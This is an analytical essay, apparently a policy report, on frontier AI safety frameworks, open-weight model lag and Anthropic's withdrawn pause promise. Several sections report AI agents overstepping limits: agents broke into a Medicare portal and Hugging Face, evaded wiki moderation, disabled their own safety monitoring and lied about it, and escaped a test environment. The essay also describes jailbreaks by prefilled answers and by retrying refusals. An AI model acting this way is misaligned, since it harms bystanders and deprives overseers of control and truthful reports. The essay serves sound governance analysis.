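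Refusals give much weaker protection. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, but the testers got past this by trying again a few times. GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's openly malicious hacking requests, but none of ten tasks that involved building an exploit. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models did, though CAISI did not check whether those answers were correct.

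CAISI and AISI also tested Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive operations. However, in 41 tasks involving the software that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser, it never managed to run code of its choice, while the best comparison models did so in 20 on average.

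Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) report FAR.AI's tests of Kimi K3.1 Pro in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*. The model complied with 0.3% of direct requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. When the researchers wrote the opening of its answer themselves, using the same short text each time, it gave harmful help on up to 99.4% of requests. People who run a model on their own computers can always write the opening of its answers, and the developer cannot monitor them, ban them or recall the model.

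### What three to seven months are worth

Suppose that a closed model crosses a threshold and its developer's safeguards work perfectly. An open model with the same ability appears after a lag of *L* months. Defenders start work on the day the closed model crosses, and need *D* months to make the ability much less dangerous. The public is then exposed for

max(0, *D* − *L*) months.

Without the safeguards, the exposure would last *D* months. The commitment therefore saves either *D* or *L* months, whichever is smaller.

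| Months defenders need | Exposure without safeguards | Exposure with a 3-month lag | Exposure with a 7-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| 24 | 24 | 21 | 17 |

The commitment prevents all of the exposure if defenders need two months, but between an eighth and just under a third if they need two years. A developer can prevent more of it by giving defenders access before the public release, as Anthropic and OpenAI do in their programmes for vetted organisations. Jailbreaks reduce the share prevented because they let attackers use the closed model before the open one is released.

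Repairing software is the most promising use of the lag between closed and open-weight models. AISI describes the lag as a window in which defenders with access to the strongest closed models can prepare. A company that finds a vulnerability and updates its customers' software within two months gets the full benefit. But many organisations are much slower. RAND cites the SamSam attacks of 2015 to 2018, in which criminals held computer systems to ransom by exploiting vulnerabilities made public between 2010 and 2012. A few extra months would do little to help organisations this slow.

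Defenders also have to distribute a fix quickly once they publish it, because attackers can study it to find the vulnerability. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had built working exploits from Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. It did this for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A long head start is of little use to a browser maker that is slow to get published fixes to its users.

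Biological defences take longer to build. Screening orders for synthetic DNA still works after weights become public, because the attacker needs a physical product from a seller. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, experts expected mandatory screening and protection against jailbreaks together to greatly reduce risk, but open weights remove the protection against jailbreaks. A legislature that started work only when a model crossed the threshold would be unlikely to pass a law and get sellers to comply within seven months, so that time is useful mainly if most of the work is already done.

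Claude Opus 4, for which Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May 2025, is an example of how the calculation might apply to biology. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released 13 months later, was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, a closed model released seven months after Opus 4. If ability in biology roughly follows general ability, which CAISI did not establish, then since June 2026 at the latest people have been able to download a model with the ability that led Anthropic to activate ASL-3. Anthropic's filters would still keep Claude from helping a weapon-maker, but the weapon-maker could use the downloaded model instead.

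The time also does little good if nobody outside the company uses it. Anthropic could not say whether Opus 4 had crossed its threshold, so governments and DNA sellers had little reason to start preparing.

Theft can almost eliminate the lag between a developer's model and an open-weight equivalent, but who benefits depends on the thief. A state would probably keep a stolen model secret, so terrorists and criminals would still have to wait for an open equivalent. Criminals who posted the weights online would end the delay for everyone. The lag also limits how much any thief gains, since a model stolen today is a few months ahead of what anyone will be able to download. Expensive security is therefore hard to justify for an old model, but the newest model always has some lead to protect.

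### The case for accepting a short delay

Supporters of if-then commitments can reply that closed models gain a new lead of a few months with every generation. If closed models stay five months ahead and their developers let defenders use them first, defenders will always have better tools than attackers who rely on open models. This argument is strong in software security, where a more capable model can find vulnerabilities before a less capable one does. It is less convincing in biology, because a better AI model does not by itself produce vaccines or inspect DNA orders.

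The lag between closed and open models could also grow. In July 2026, AISI warned that its results could not be used to predict whether open models would repeat the large jump in hacking ability that closed models had made in April. By December, an open model had reached Mythos 5's level, and AISI judged that the lag had broadly held. But the lag had shrunk from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months by mid-2026, so a developer would be unwise to plan on a longer one.

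Others object to treating the spread of open models purely as a loss. AISI notes that users can keep their data private, adapt a model to their own work, and rely on a version that the provider cannot change or withdraw, and that some kinds of safety research require access to weights. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, which hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the article, calls this overstated because attackers such as criminal groups can change their tactics in a week, faster than defenders such as hospitals can adapt.

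A threshold for open models could take these benefits into account by measuring how much danger a release adds to that of models people can already download. If a similar model is already public, withholding another one protects few people and denies its benefits to many. But the baseline again moves with each release, so a series of small steps could make a very dangerous model public without any single release appearing to matter.

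An open-weight developer could reduce the danger and keep most of the benefits by delaying the release of the weights. Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on its own service on 24 October 2026 and promised to release the weights by 4 November, 11 days later. If a model crossed a stated threshold, the developer could instead wait several months, give defenders access first, and publish the weights once those defenders had repaired the most serious vulnerabilities.

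## Harms in 2026 that no capability threshold covered

Delaying a release gives defenders time only if something triggers the delay. Even a well-placed threshold for biological weapons does not require a company to do anything about a model that is dangerous in some other way. In 2026, AI companies had to deal with several dangers that their thresholds did not cover.

### Claude Mythos Preview and hacking

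On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that it would not release its most capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the general public. It offered the model to organisations that maintain important software, under terms that allowed only cybersecurity work. The Decoder compares this with OpenAI's reluctance to release GPT-2 seven years earlier, before any company had a frontier safety framework.

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview mainly because of its hacking ability. With little human steering, the model could find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to a program's makers) in major operating systems and web browsers. Claude Opus 4.6 had turned a set of Firefox flaws into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so reliably in a similar test, although Anthropic had removed some of the browser's usual defences. It also completed a simulated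 attack on a company network, a task that would take an expert more than ten hours. But it failed to complete an attack on a simulated industrial network and found no new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox (a sealed-off test environment).

Anthropic's thresholds did not require it to withhold the model. The company wrote in a footnote to the model's system card that its decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), which had taken effect five days earlier, contained four thresholds, covering known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, sabotage by AI systems in sensitive positions, and automated research. Anthropic judged in the system card that the catastrophic risks it tracks under this policy remained low.

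Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had already listed cyber operations as a capability that might need stronger safeguards, and gave the discovery of new zero-day exploits as an example. Anthropic set no threshold because it did not yet know where to set one or which safeguards to attach. It also thought that defensive uses of the same ability might make extra safeguards unnecessary. It promised to keep assessing the risk and to consider giving different users different levels of access, which is roughly what it did with Mythos Preview.

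Version 3.0 dropped the entry. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic gave no explanation in the policy, and suggest that the company may have come to see cyberattacks as unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The new version took effect on 24 February 2026, the same day that Anthropic made an early version of Mythos Preview widely available to its staff. The shared date isn't evidence of motive. Anthropic has revised the policy four times since then, and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) still has no threshold for hacking.

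The gap depends partly on which document one reads. Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, which it published to meet a requirement of California law, does cover cyberattacks and sorts models into tiers of capability. Anthropic's voluntary policy defines a catastrophe as a threat to human existence or a fundamental destabilisation of global systems, while the compliance framework's definition includes a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes $1 billion in damage. A serious cyberattack could meet the second definition without coming close to the first.

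Most companies' frameworks cover cyberattacks, so the gap is not a limit of if-then commitments in general. But it shows that a company can foresee a danger and still have no threshold for it.

### Good judgement without a rule

With Mythos Preview, Anthropic in effect carried out an if-then commitment that it had never written down. Early signs in training suggested that the model would be unusually capable, so the company for the first time spent 24 hours checking a model's behaviour before letting staff use it widely. It then restricted access because testing revealed the hacking ability. It said it would block the most dangerous hacking requests in later models for general use, and in June it released Fable 5 with such filters.

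To Anthropic's credit, its staff noticed a danger outside the company's policy and gave up the wider sales that a general release would have brought. The company also clarified in April that it remains free to pause development, or take other measures, even when its policy does not require them.

But a policy that allows a restriction is much weaker than one that requires it. Anthropic could have released Mythos Preview to everyone without breaking its scaling policy. Its competitors could not have predicted the restriction, and its customers had no stated condition under which it would end. A company with less money, or further behind its rivals, could have made the opposite choice under the same policy.

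### What the agents did without instructions

Capability thresholds are based on what a model can do, but in several of the 2026 incidents, AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) did things nobody had asked them to do.

In June, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Coker reports in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026) that it accessed both public and non-public files. The Australian government learned of this only in September, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026). He called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable" (*Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, Information Age, November 2026). Officials may have been slow too, since emails and texts cited in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's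 Medicare breach* (2026) show delays and worries in Canberra.

By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026). Its disclosures began in July with its agents' break-in at the model-hosting site Hugging Face, DW reported. Outsiders discovered some of the other incidents first. From mid-May, agents made more than 15,000 edits to a German-language coding wiki and used it as a message board. When the moderators began deleting pages in June, one agent posted a workaround on a backup page for the others, Fortune (2026) reports. The activity stopped abruptly after visitors linked to OpenAI came to the site. The researchers who documented the case took this as a sign that the company had found out.

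OpenAI disclosed the wiki incident only after those researchers published their findings. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* quotes the company's explanation that the case was "similar to the ones we'd shared". Two days after its first report, Fortune (2026) described more affected websites, including a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher. Agents had also written one person's access key for a crime database into a public log. The harm in each case was small, and much of it fell on people who had no dealings with OpenAI.

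OpenAI described two more worrying cases on 20 October. As ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026), agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said this might be "benign" over-persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation.

Anthropic's models also escaped from a test environment, according to IT Pro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*. OpenAI and Anthropic both put much of the blame on small operational mistakes that gave agents internet access, and on tasks so difficult that the agents resorted to cheating.

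Nobody can yet tell from public records which company's agents behave worst. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 incidents from public sources, and 21 come from Anthropic's system cards. That share probably has more to do with how much Anthropic publishes than with how its models behave.

### Why no threshold was triggered

These incidents triggered no if-then commitments, whether the models behind them were above or below a company's hacking threshold, because tests of ability trigger those commitments. A hacking threshold also leads mainly to safeguards against malicious users, such as account bans and request filters, which do little about an agent that breaks into a website while working on a harmless task.

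Anthropic's threshold for sabotage comes closer. It applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets and some capacity to pursue goals and deceive. Above this threshold, Anthropic promises to report on its models' abilities and tendencies and how it monitors them. But the threshold is about sabotage that could lead to a global catastrophe, and a break-in at a statistics portal is far less serious.

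More reliable models will not necessarily cause fewer incidents. Anthropic called Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far, but thought it probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any model the company had released. Anthropic compared the model to an experienced mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but takes clients to more dangerous places. If a new agent misbehaves a tenth as often per task as the old one, but people give it thirty times as many tasks, the number of incidents triples.

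A developer could instead write a commitment triggered by a model's conduct. For example, if an agent enters a computer system without permission outside a test, then all agents of that kind lose internet access until the company has found and fixed the cause. Such a rule would avoid the problem of weak elicitation, because it responds to behaviour that has already happened and doesn't require an estimate of what the model might be able to do.

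A rule that takes effect only after an incident is useful only if smaller incidents come before a catastrophe. The company also has to detect the behaviour and admit to it, and the wiki case suggests that it might do neither promptly. Agents that weaken monitoring would make detection even harder, because they remove the evidence that the rule depends on.

### Harm that builds up over many conversations

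Eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida sued in June. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not (Tech Policy Press, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, October 2026). According to the complaints, the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has "industry-leading age-specific protections".

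If these allegations are true, the harm did not require any new and dangerous ability. A model can encourage a delusion simply by being fluent and agreeable, and chatbots have been both for years. What makes the harm large is the number of users. Bengio and colleagues estimate that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week. Suppose, with an invented rate, that one user in 100,000 suffers serious harm in a year. That would be 7,000 people. A developer that followed 1,000 users for a year before release would probably see no cases at all, since the chance of that is

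(1 − 1/100,000)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99%.

Companies test for some of these problems. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview has an appendix with results on child safety, self-harm and eating disorders, but none of the thresholds in the company's scaling policy depends on those results. Anthropic also left highly persuasive AI out of its 2025 commitments because it thought nobody understood the risk well enough.

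Karnofsky concedes that if-then commitments are a poor fit for harms of this kind. They are meant mainly for dangers that people can and should prevent, rather than ones they can deal with afterwards. If the 7,000 cases in the example are spread evenly over the year, a developer that notices the problem and fixes it after three months still prevents about 5,250 of them. But a fix three months after somebody has released a deadly virus cannot undo the release. Early cases of a slow harm also show developers what needs fixing, which they can only guess at when testing before release.

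However, reacting to harms works only if somebody counts the cases and can link them to a model. A suicide may have many causes, and the conversations that would show a chatbot's part in it are private. Lawsuits can reveal such evidence, but usually long after the harm.

### Gradual loss of human influence

A gradual loss of human control is even harder to fit to a capability threshold. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose control of their societies without any AI system seizing power. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers and customers. As AI does more of the work, institutions will have less reason to respond to what people want. Each step may look sensible, such as letting a model sort benefit claims because it is faster than the staff, and control is not lost at any single release.

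Limits can be set on gradual changes. Governments limit air pollution, although no single car makes the air unsafe. A government could likewise measure the share of its decisions that no person reviews, and stop automating when that share reached a set level. But a developer's threshold applies only to its own models. If one company withheld a model, a ministry could automate the same decisions with another company's. The limit would have to bind the organisations that use AI, which no frontier safety framework can do.

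Karnofsky's alternative of noticing and reacting also looks weaker here than it does for chatbots. A court can still order OpenAI to change ChatGPT after thousands of bad conversations. But if people gradually lose influence over their institutions, they also lose the means to correct the problem once they notice it. Waiting for clear evidence of this danger would therefore be a bad plan, though this doesn't show that the danger is likely.

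### Would commitments written in 2020 have been triggered already?

Some critics think people have become used to AI behaviour that would once have alarmed them. They propose retroactive if-then commitments, under which developers would act as though they had written their promises several years ago. Someone writing a commitment in 2020 might well have called for a pause if an AI system appeared to deceive people or only pretended to share its developers' aims. Models have since done things that look like this. The critics therefore want companies to stop development until safety researchers agree on the right safeguards and the companies adopt them. They argue that precautions should apply when a model might be dangerous, even if it has not definitely crossed such a line.

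An OpenAI agent denied weakening its monitoring. Anthropic reports that its models took clearly forbidden actions in rare cases and, even more rarely, seemed to hide them deliberately. Both companies continued to develop new models.

But hindsight makes the argument look stronger than it is. Nobody knows what commitments people would have written in 2020, and it is easy to pick ones whose thresholds models have since reached. Some of those commitments would have been mistakes. If one had called for a pause when a model matched top virologists on a written test, OpenAI's o3 would have triggered it by April 2025, but novices in the Active Site trial that summer got no clear benefit from AI models.

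A fairer test is a warning that a company actually wrote. In May 2025, Anthropic listed finding zero-day exploits as an ability that might need stronger safeguards. Less than a year later, Mythos Preview had that ability, and Anthropic restricted access to the model. The warning was a good guide, even though Anthropic had by then deleted it from the policy.

How much an old warning still matters depends on what people have learned since. Researchers ran an experiment that gives good reason to worry less about the virology test. There is also some reason to worry less about agents that break into computer systems, because the companies have traced many cases to mistakes they can correct. The critics' case is strongest for the agents that weakened their own monitoring, since OpenAI admits that it has no satisfying explanation for them.

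But their remedy, a pause until safety researchers agree, goes too far. Researchers disagree about so much that the pause could last indefinitely, and it would lose the support of people who accepted if-then commitments as an alternative to a moratorium. A more modest rule would keep most of the benefit. Developers could publish a dated list of behaviours that would alarm them in future models, and promise not to drop any without publicly explaining what changed their minds. Anthropic's removal of cyber operations from its policy would have broken this rule.

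### Leaving the rest to other rules

Defenders of if-then commitments can answer most of this by pointing out that thresholds were meant for a few extreme risks. Anthropic says in its policy that it leaves other harms to its usage rules and its research on social effects, so that the policy stays focused on the catastrophic risks the company considers most important. This narrow focus makes sense, because a company that had to consider a pause over every kind of harm a chatbot can do would either pause constantly or, more likely, stop taking the promise seriously.

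This answer is persuasive for the harms in the state lawsuits. Consumer protection law existed long before ChatGPT, and courts can award damages and order changes without anyone first defining a dangerous capability. The answer is less persuasive for agents. Laws against computer intrusion are generally written for cases where a person meant to break in, and the new state AI laws, which require serious incidents to be reported, are only beginning to take effect. Calcalist reports that after the wiki case became public, OpenAI admitted that AI companies had no clear standard for reporting this kind of misbehaviour. Until such a standard exists, the company decides which incidents outsiders hear about. Australia waited about three months to hear about the incident involving Medicare.

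## Anthropic's withdrawal of its promise to pause

Even if a threshold covers a danger, its value depends on how the company responds when a model reaches it. In 2023, Anthropic promised to pause in that situation. It withdrew the promise in February 2026, before ever having to act on it.

### The promise and its exceptions

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in bold type on its second page, committed the company to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to follow its safety procedures. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the passage from an old online argument in which an Anthropic researcher cited it against a sceptic. Anthropic also promised to write the tests for each safety level by the time it built models at the level below, so that the next stopping point would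 always be stated.

The first version of the policy had a narrow exception for an "extreme emergency". Anthropic might loosen its restrictions if, for example, a clearly bad actor was scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and AI could help to stop it. Williams and Freund describe how Anthropic broadened this exception in October 2024. It could now lower its safeguards if another developer was creating a serious risk to the world and had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then acknowledge the overall danger, including from its own models, and press the US government to regulate.

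The first exception was for a rogue actor, but the second could apply to any strong competitor with weak safeguards, which is a much more ordinary situation. Anthropic put the second exception in a footnote, where someone reading the promise could easily miss it.

In March 2025, two months before ASL-3 took effect, Anthropic dropped its commitment to write tests for the next safety level in advance. It explained that thresholds do not fall neatly into levels, and promised instead to reconsider its whole list of them whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

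### What version 3.0 dropped, kept and added

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) drops the general promise to stop when safeguards are missing. Anthropic also gave up specifying safeguards for levels above ASL-3 because it had found fixed lists too rigid. The new policy no longer promises the written safety case that the old one required once a model could do a junior researcher's job.

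The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks every frontier developer should do. Its recommendations for the industry include that developers of the most dangerous models should make a strong argument that no user, thief or insider could cause a catastrophe with them. Anthropic would like independent bodies to judge such arguments. It says of the recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

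Anthropic kept the ASL-3 protections against known chemical and biological weapons, and Williams and Freund stress that it did not lower any existing safeguard. It also kept a senior officer responsible for the policy, a channel for staff to report violations anonymously, and a yearly outside check on whether it follows its own procedures.

Anthropic also added a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals that it grades itself against but does not treat as hard commitments. In February 2026, for example, the company set a goal of finding jailbreaks of its weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its bounty programme combined, by 1 January 2027. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company reached this goal on 6 October with an automated system. The result is encouraging, although Anthropic chose the goal, ran the comparison and judged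 the outcome.

The other addition is the Risk Report, in which Anthropic assesses the overall danger from its models, including some unreleased ones, and explains why it thinks the benefits justify the risk. The company may conclude that the industry's models pose a high risk and still go ahead, partly because competitors would create the danger anyway. It must then compare itself with those competitors and describe what it has done to promote regulation. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees, must approve. Anthropic requires a full outside review only if the report covers a model past the AI research threshold and leaves out important information.

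Anthropic still makes some conditional promises to delay. If it has or is about to have a model past the research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong case that the catastrophic risk is under control or until it loses its lead. If every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards, Anthropic will match them, and delay until it can. If a single competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to do so, but will not necessarily delay. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and reserve the right to weaken them, whereas it now starts from weaker ones and adds to them if others do or if it has a clear lead.

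Anthropic made smaller changes afterwards. In April 2026, it said it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too, and it later gave the trust the power to demand an outside review and to approve the reviewers. Until July, all regular-clearance staff were guaranteed access to the complete Risk Reports. Version 3.4 reduced that guarantee to at least 200 employees, with the remaining staff getting a version with minimal redactions. This weakens a check on secrecy, because Anthropic had pointed to its regular-clearance staff as people who could object if the public version left out too much. On 2 December 2026, Anthropic still listed version 3.4 as current.

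### Why Anthropic changed its mind

Anthropic's test results were too ambiguous to help it much in persuading governments and competitors to act. In February, Anthropic said that US policy had shifted towards competitiveness and economic growth, and that safety had gained no real traction at the federal level. California and New York did pass laws requiring companies to publish safety frameworks, which Anthropic counts among the successes of its own policy.

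Karnofsky led the rewrite and had argued for it for about a year. He says Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the next thresholds, for state weapons programmes and for dramatically faster AI research, within about two years. The company would then have needed to protect its models from state-backed attackers, which RAND's work on security suggests no company can fully do alone. Karnofsky saw no way to meet this requirement in time except to stop development, possibly for years, or to restrict the models so severely that the effect would be similar. Anthropic considered defining the higher safety levels so that it could easily meet them, but decided this would defeat their purpose.

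Anthropic and Karnofsky also thought that pausing alone could make the world less safe. Anthropic argues that if careful companies stopped, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research on the best models. Karnofsky adds that a pause in the political climate of early 2026 would have made Anthropic look alarmist and helped its competitors raise money and recruit. He thinks governments are more likely to back a slowdown if the company asking for it is winning.

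The weak point in this argument is its assumption that the world is safer with Anthropic at the frontier, since every developer has a reason to believe that about itself. Anthropic also conceded that the situation it described, in which it stops and reckless competitors carry on, had not yet arisen. Still, the assumption could be true, and if it is, a promise to stop regardless of what others do would be a poor one.

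Karnofsky's other complaint is that the old promise distorted the company's work. He thinks public goals motivate staff best when they are ambitious but achievable, as resistance to jailbreaks turned out to be. Safeguards against states were so far out of reach that teams could only try long shots or make small improvements. Even at ASL-3, the focus on a few prominent measures, such as limits on how fast data could leave the company's servers, may have drawn effort away from routine security.

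### When an honest answer would stop the company

The old policy also gave Anthropic an incentive to find that its models had not crossed a threshold. The higher thresholds would have required a pause, which would have badly damaged the company and, in Karnofsky's view, done little good for the public. He reports enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities and that safeguards were on track. He does not think this led Anthropic to make any unreasonable calls.

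Nobody has to lie for such pressure to change a result. Suppose, with invented figures, that an impartial review would put the chance that a model has crossed a threshold at 40%, and that the company must act if the chance is above 10%. The reviewers make five judgement calls, about which tests to trust, whom to survey and so on. Each call is defensible, but each goes the convenient way and cuts the estimate by a quarter. The result is

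0.40 × 0.75⁵ ≈ 9.5%,

and the company carries on. Clear tests would leave little room for this. The higher thresholds combined the vaguest tests with the most expensive consequences, so the temptation was greatest where outsiders would have found it hardest to notice.

An escape clause does not solve the problem. Williams and Freund point out that a company that wanted to use one would have reason to argue that its contribution to the risk was small, even when it was not.

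If Karnofsky is right, Anthropic should find it easier to admit that it has crossed a threshold now that doing so no longer commits it to a pause. It has since made one such admission, on 10 November 2026, when it stated in an amendment to the prospectus for its share offering that it had met its AI research threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that it based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", and not on its current models. The policy allows this because a doubling in the pace of AI progress counts whether Anthropic observes it or expects it. (If effective compute normally grew ninefold in a year, a doubled pace would mean about 81-fold growth.) A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold by itself, "though this assessment is uncertain".

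This is only modest support for Karnofsky. A company selling shares can face legal action for misleading investors, which is another reason to be candid. The admission may also have come late. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for which Anthropic shared extensive private data, agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. An admission is also easier to make when it commits the company to less, and under the old policy a finding of this kind would have required security that Anthropic did not have.

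### When a company will keep a promise it can rewrite

The difficulty with the original promise would have faced any developer. It develops in steps.

1. A company promises to pause years before it expects to have to. The promise costs little at first and brings immediate benefits, such as public trust and recruits who care about safety.
2. When a model nears the threshold, the pause acquires a price in lost sales and a lost lead.
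3. The company can now keep its promise, break it openly, or rewrite it first.
4. It will keep the promise if pausing is the better choice anyway, or if breaking and rewriting would both cost more than the pause.
5. Competitors and governments can work this out in advance. If they expect the company to rewrite the promise, they have no reason to change their own plans because of it.

An example with invented figures shows what can lead developers to keep the promise to pause. Developers A and B are equally advanced, and each has a model whose safeguards are not ready. The market is worth 6. They split it equally if both pause or both continue, but if only one continues, that developer takes all of it. Each unsafe model that goes ahead lowers each developer's payoff by 2, through accidents or public anger.

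| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets −2, B gets 4 |
| A continues | A gets 4, B gets −2 | A gets −1, B gets −1 |

Both would rather pause together than continue together. But A gains 1 by continuing whatever B does, and B gains 1 by continuing whatever A does. If A has promised to pause and can drop the promise without penalty, it will, and both end up with −1.

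This changes if B is a year behind and A can finish its safeguards in that time. A can then pause and still take the whole market, which leaves it with 5 after subtracting perhaps 1 for the delay. Continuing would give it 6 − 2 = 4, so A prefers to pause even without a promise. Anthropic's remaining commitment to delay when it is clearly ahead is therefore believable, but it applies where a company loses least by pausing. A company in a close race will rarely have clear evidence that nobody else is about to catch up.

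A penalty can also make A keep its promise. If breaking the promise lowers A's payoff by 2, through fines, lost staff or lost trust, A does better to pause whatever B does. But B has promised nothing, so it continues, and A gets −2. Without the promise, A would have got −1, so it gains by rewriting the promise first if doing so lowers its payoff by less than 1. A heavy penalty for breaking a promise is therefore of little use if the penalty for rewriting it is small. If a law imposes the penalty on both developers and neither can rewrite the law, both pause and each gets 3.

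The third possibility is a matching promise, under which A pauses for as long as B does. If A can quickly see whether B has paused, and B believes that A will respond, B must choose between a joint pause worth 3 and a race worth −1, so it pauses. A could still gain 1 by continuing while B pauses, so it must face a penalty of more than 1 for cheating.

Matching fails if B does not want a joint pause. A developer that thinks the danger is imaginary and expects to win might value the race at the full 6, and would turn down a pause worth 3. Karnofsky believes some companies close behind the leaders would treat a pause by Anthropic as an opportunity, so he doesn't see the race as a coordination problem. But even B in the table would take advantage of a pause by A alone. To show that matching would fail, he would need evidence that these companies would keep going even if everyone else paused,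 and he does not name them.

The example also shows why the 2024 escape clause was tempting. Anthropic had reasoned that once a competitor had created a serious danger, its own models would add little to that danger. In the example, if a second unsafe model did no further harm, A would gain 3 instead of 1 by following B.

### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's clauses on competitors

When OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it added its own clause, which lets it lower its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, judge that lowering its requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the change. It must also stay more protective than the other developer.

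The last condition is useful because two companies that each promise to be stricter than the other cannot drive each other's standards down. Anthropic's 2024 clause had no similar condition. Even with it, both companies could still lower their standards to just above those of a careless third company.

Google DeepMind was closer to Anthropic's present position a year earlier. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, it recommended some safeguards for the industry as a whole, because they would benefit society much less if only one company adopted them. It said its own adoption might depend on whether others did the same. The pause Anthropic gave up was therefore never a settled standard among the leading companies, and by 2025 all three had policies that took competitors' actions into account.

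### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

The strongest complaint is that people made decisions because of the promise. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Some said they were ready to pause if they could not protect their models from state-backed hackers. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance, argues that Anthropic and its staff used the commitments to dismiss critics and to recruit people worried about safety. He says they also used them to argue for voluntary promises when governments were more willing to impose strict rules. In his view, commitments exist so that others can rely on them in bad conditions, so a company that keeps its promise only in good conditions has not made a commitment.

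Anthropic employees have partly accepted this. Drake Thomas, whom Mowshowitz quotes, says that much of the first policy and many statements by staff in 2023 and 2024 made the commitments sound far more ironclad than they were. He calls this poor judgement and includes himself in the criticism. But he points out that no version of the policy defined what a commitment was. He also disagrees that the policy held back regulation, since he says it was meant to show lawmakers rules that worked. Evan Hubinger, who once cited the bold passage, maintains that he was only explaining where the lines were, not claiming that they would never move.

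Anthropic continued to present its policy as a promise after some of the people responsible for it had concluded that the promise was a mistake. Thomas says that staff could read early discussions of a policy like version 3.0 in January 2025, and Karnofsky began pushing for the change the following month. In May 2025, Anthropic still introduced its policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards. This does not prove bad faith, since companies often debate changes that they never make, but outsiders went on relying on the promise in the meantime.

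Anthropic did not technically violate its policy. It had always reserved the right to revise the policy, and it announced the change before it had a model that would have forced it to stop. Mowshowitz gives the company credit for announcing the change in advance. Habryka thinks that the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it. He wants the company to stop scaling and campaign for a general pause, but thinks it would be strange to do so merely because of an old promise. He and Mowshowitz nonetheless hold that a company should face consequences for breaking its word, even when breaking it is the right decision, because otherwise the next promise would be worth nothing.

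This fits the example of the two developers. Public anger is the main penalty for dropping a voluntary promise, so if critics forgive every well-explained revision, developers can rewrite their promises without penalty. Karnofsky would like people to judge each revision on its merits, without a strong presumption against loosening. That would make bad rules easier to correct, but would also remove much of what made the original promise more than a plan. Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic should now say it "intends" to do things and stop using the word "committed".

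Anthropic's defenders also tend to pass over a difference between the 2024 clause and the new policy. Under the old clause, Anthropic could relax only if a competitor had reached a threshold or was close to it. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic can now be the first to reach a threshold without having to stop, unless it is far ahead or its competitors all have strong safeguards.

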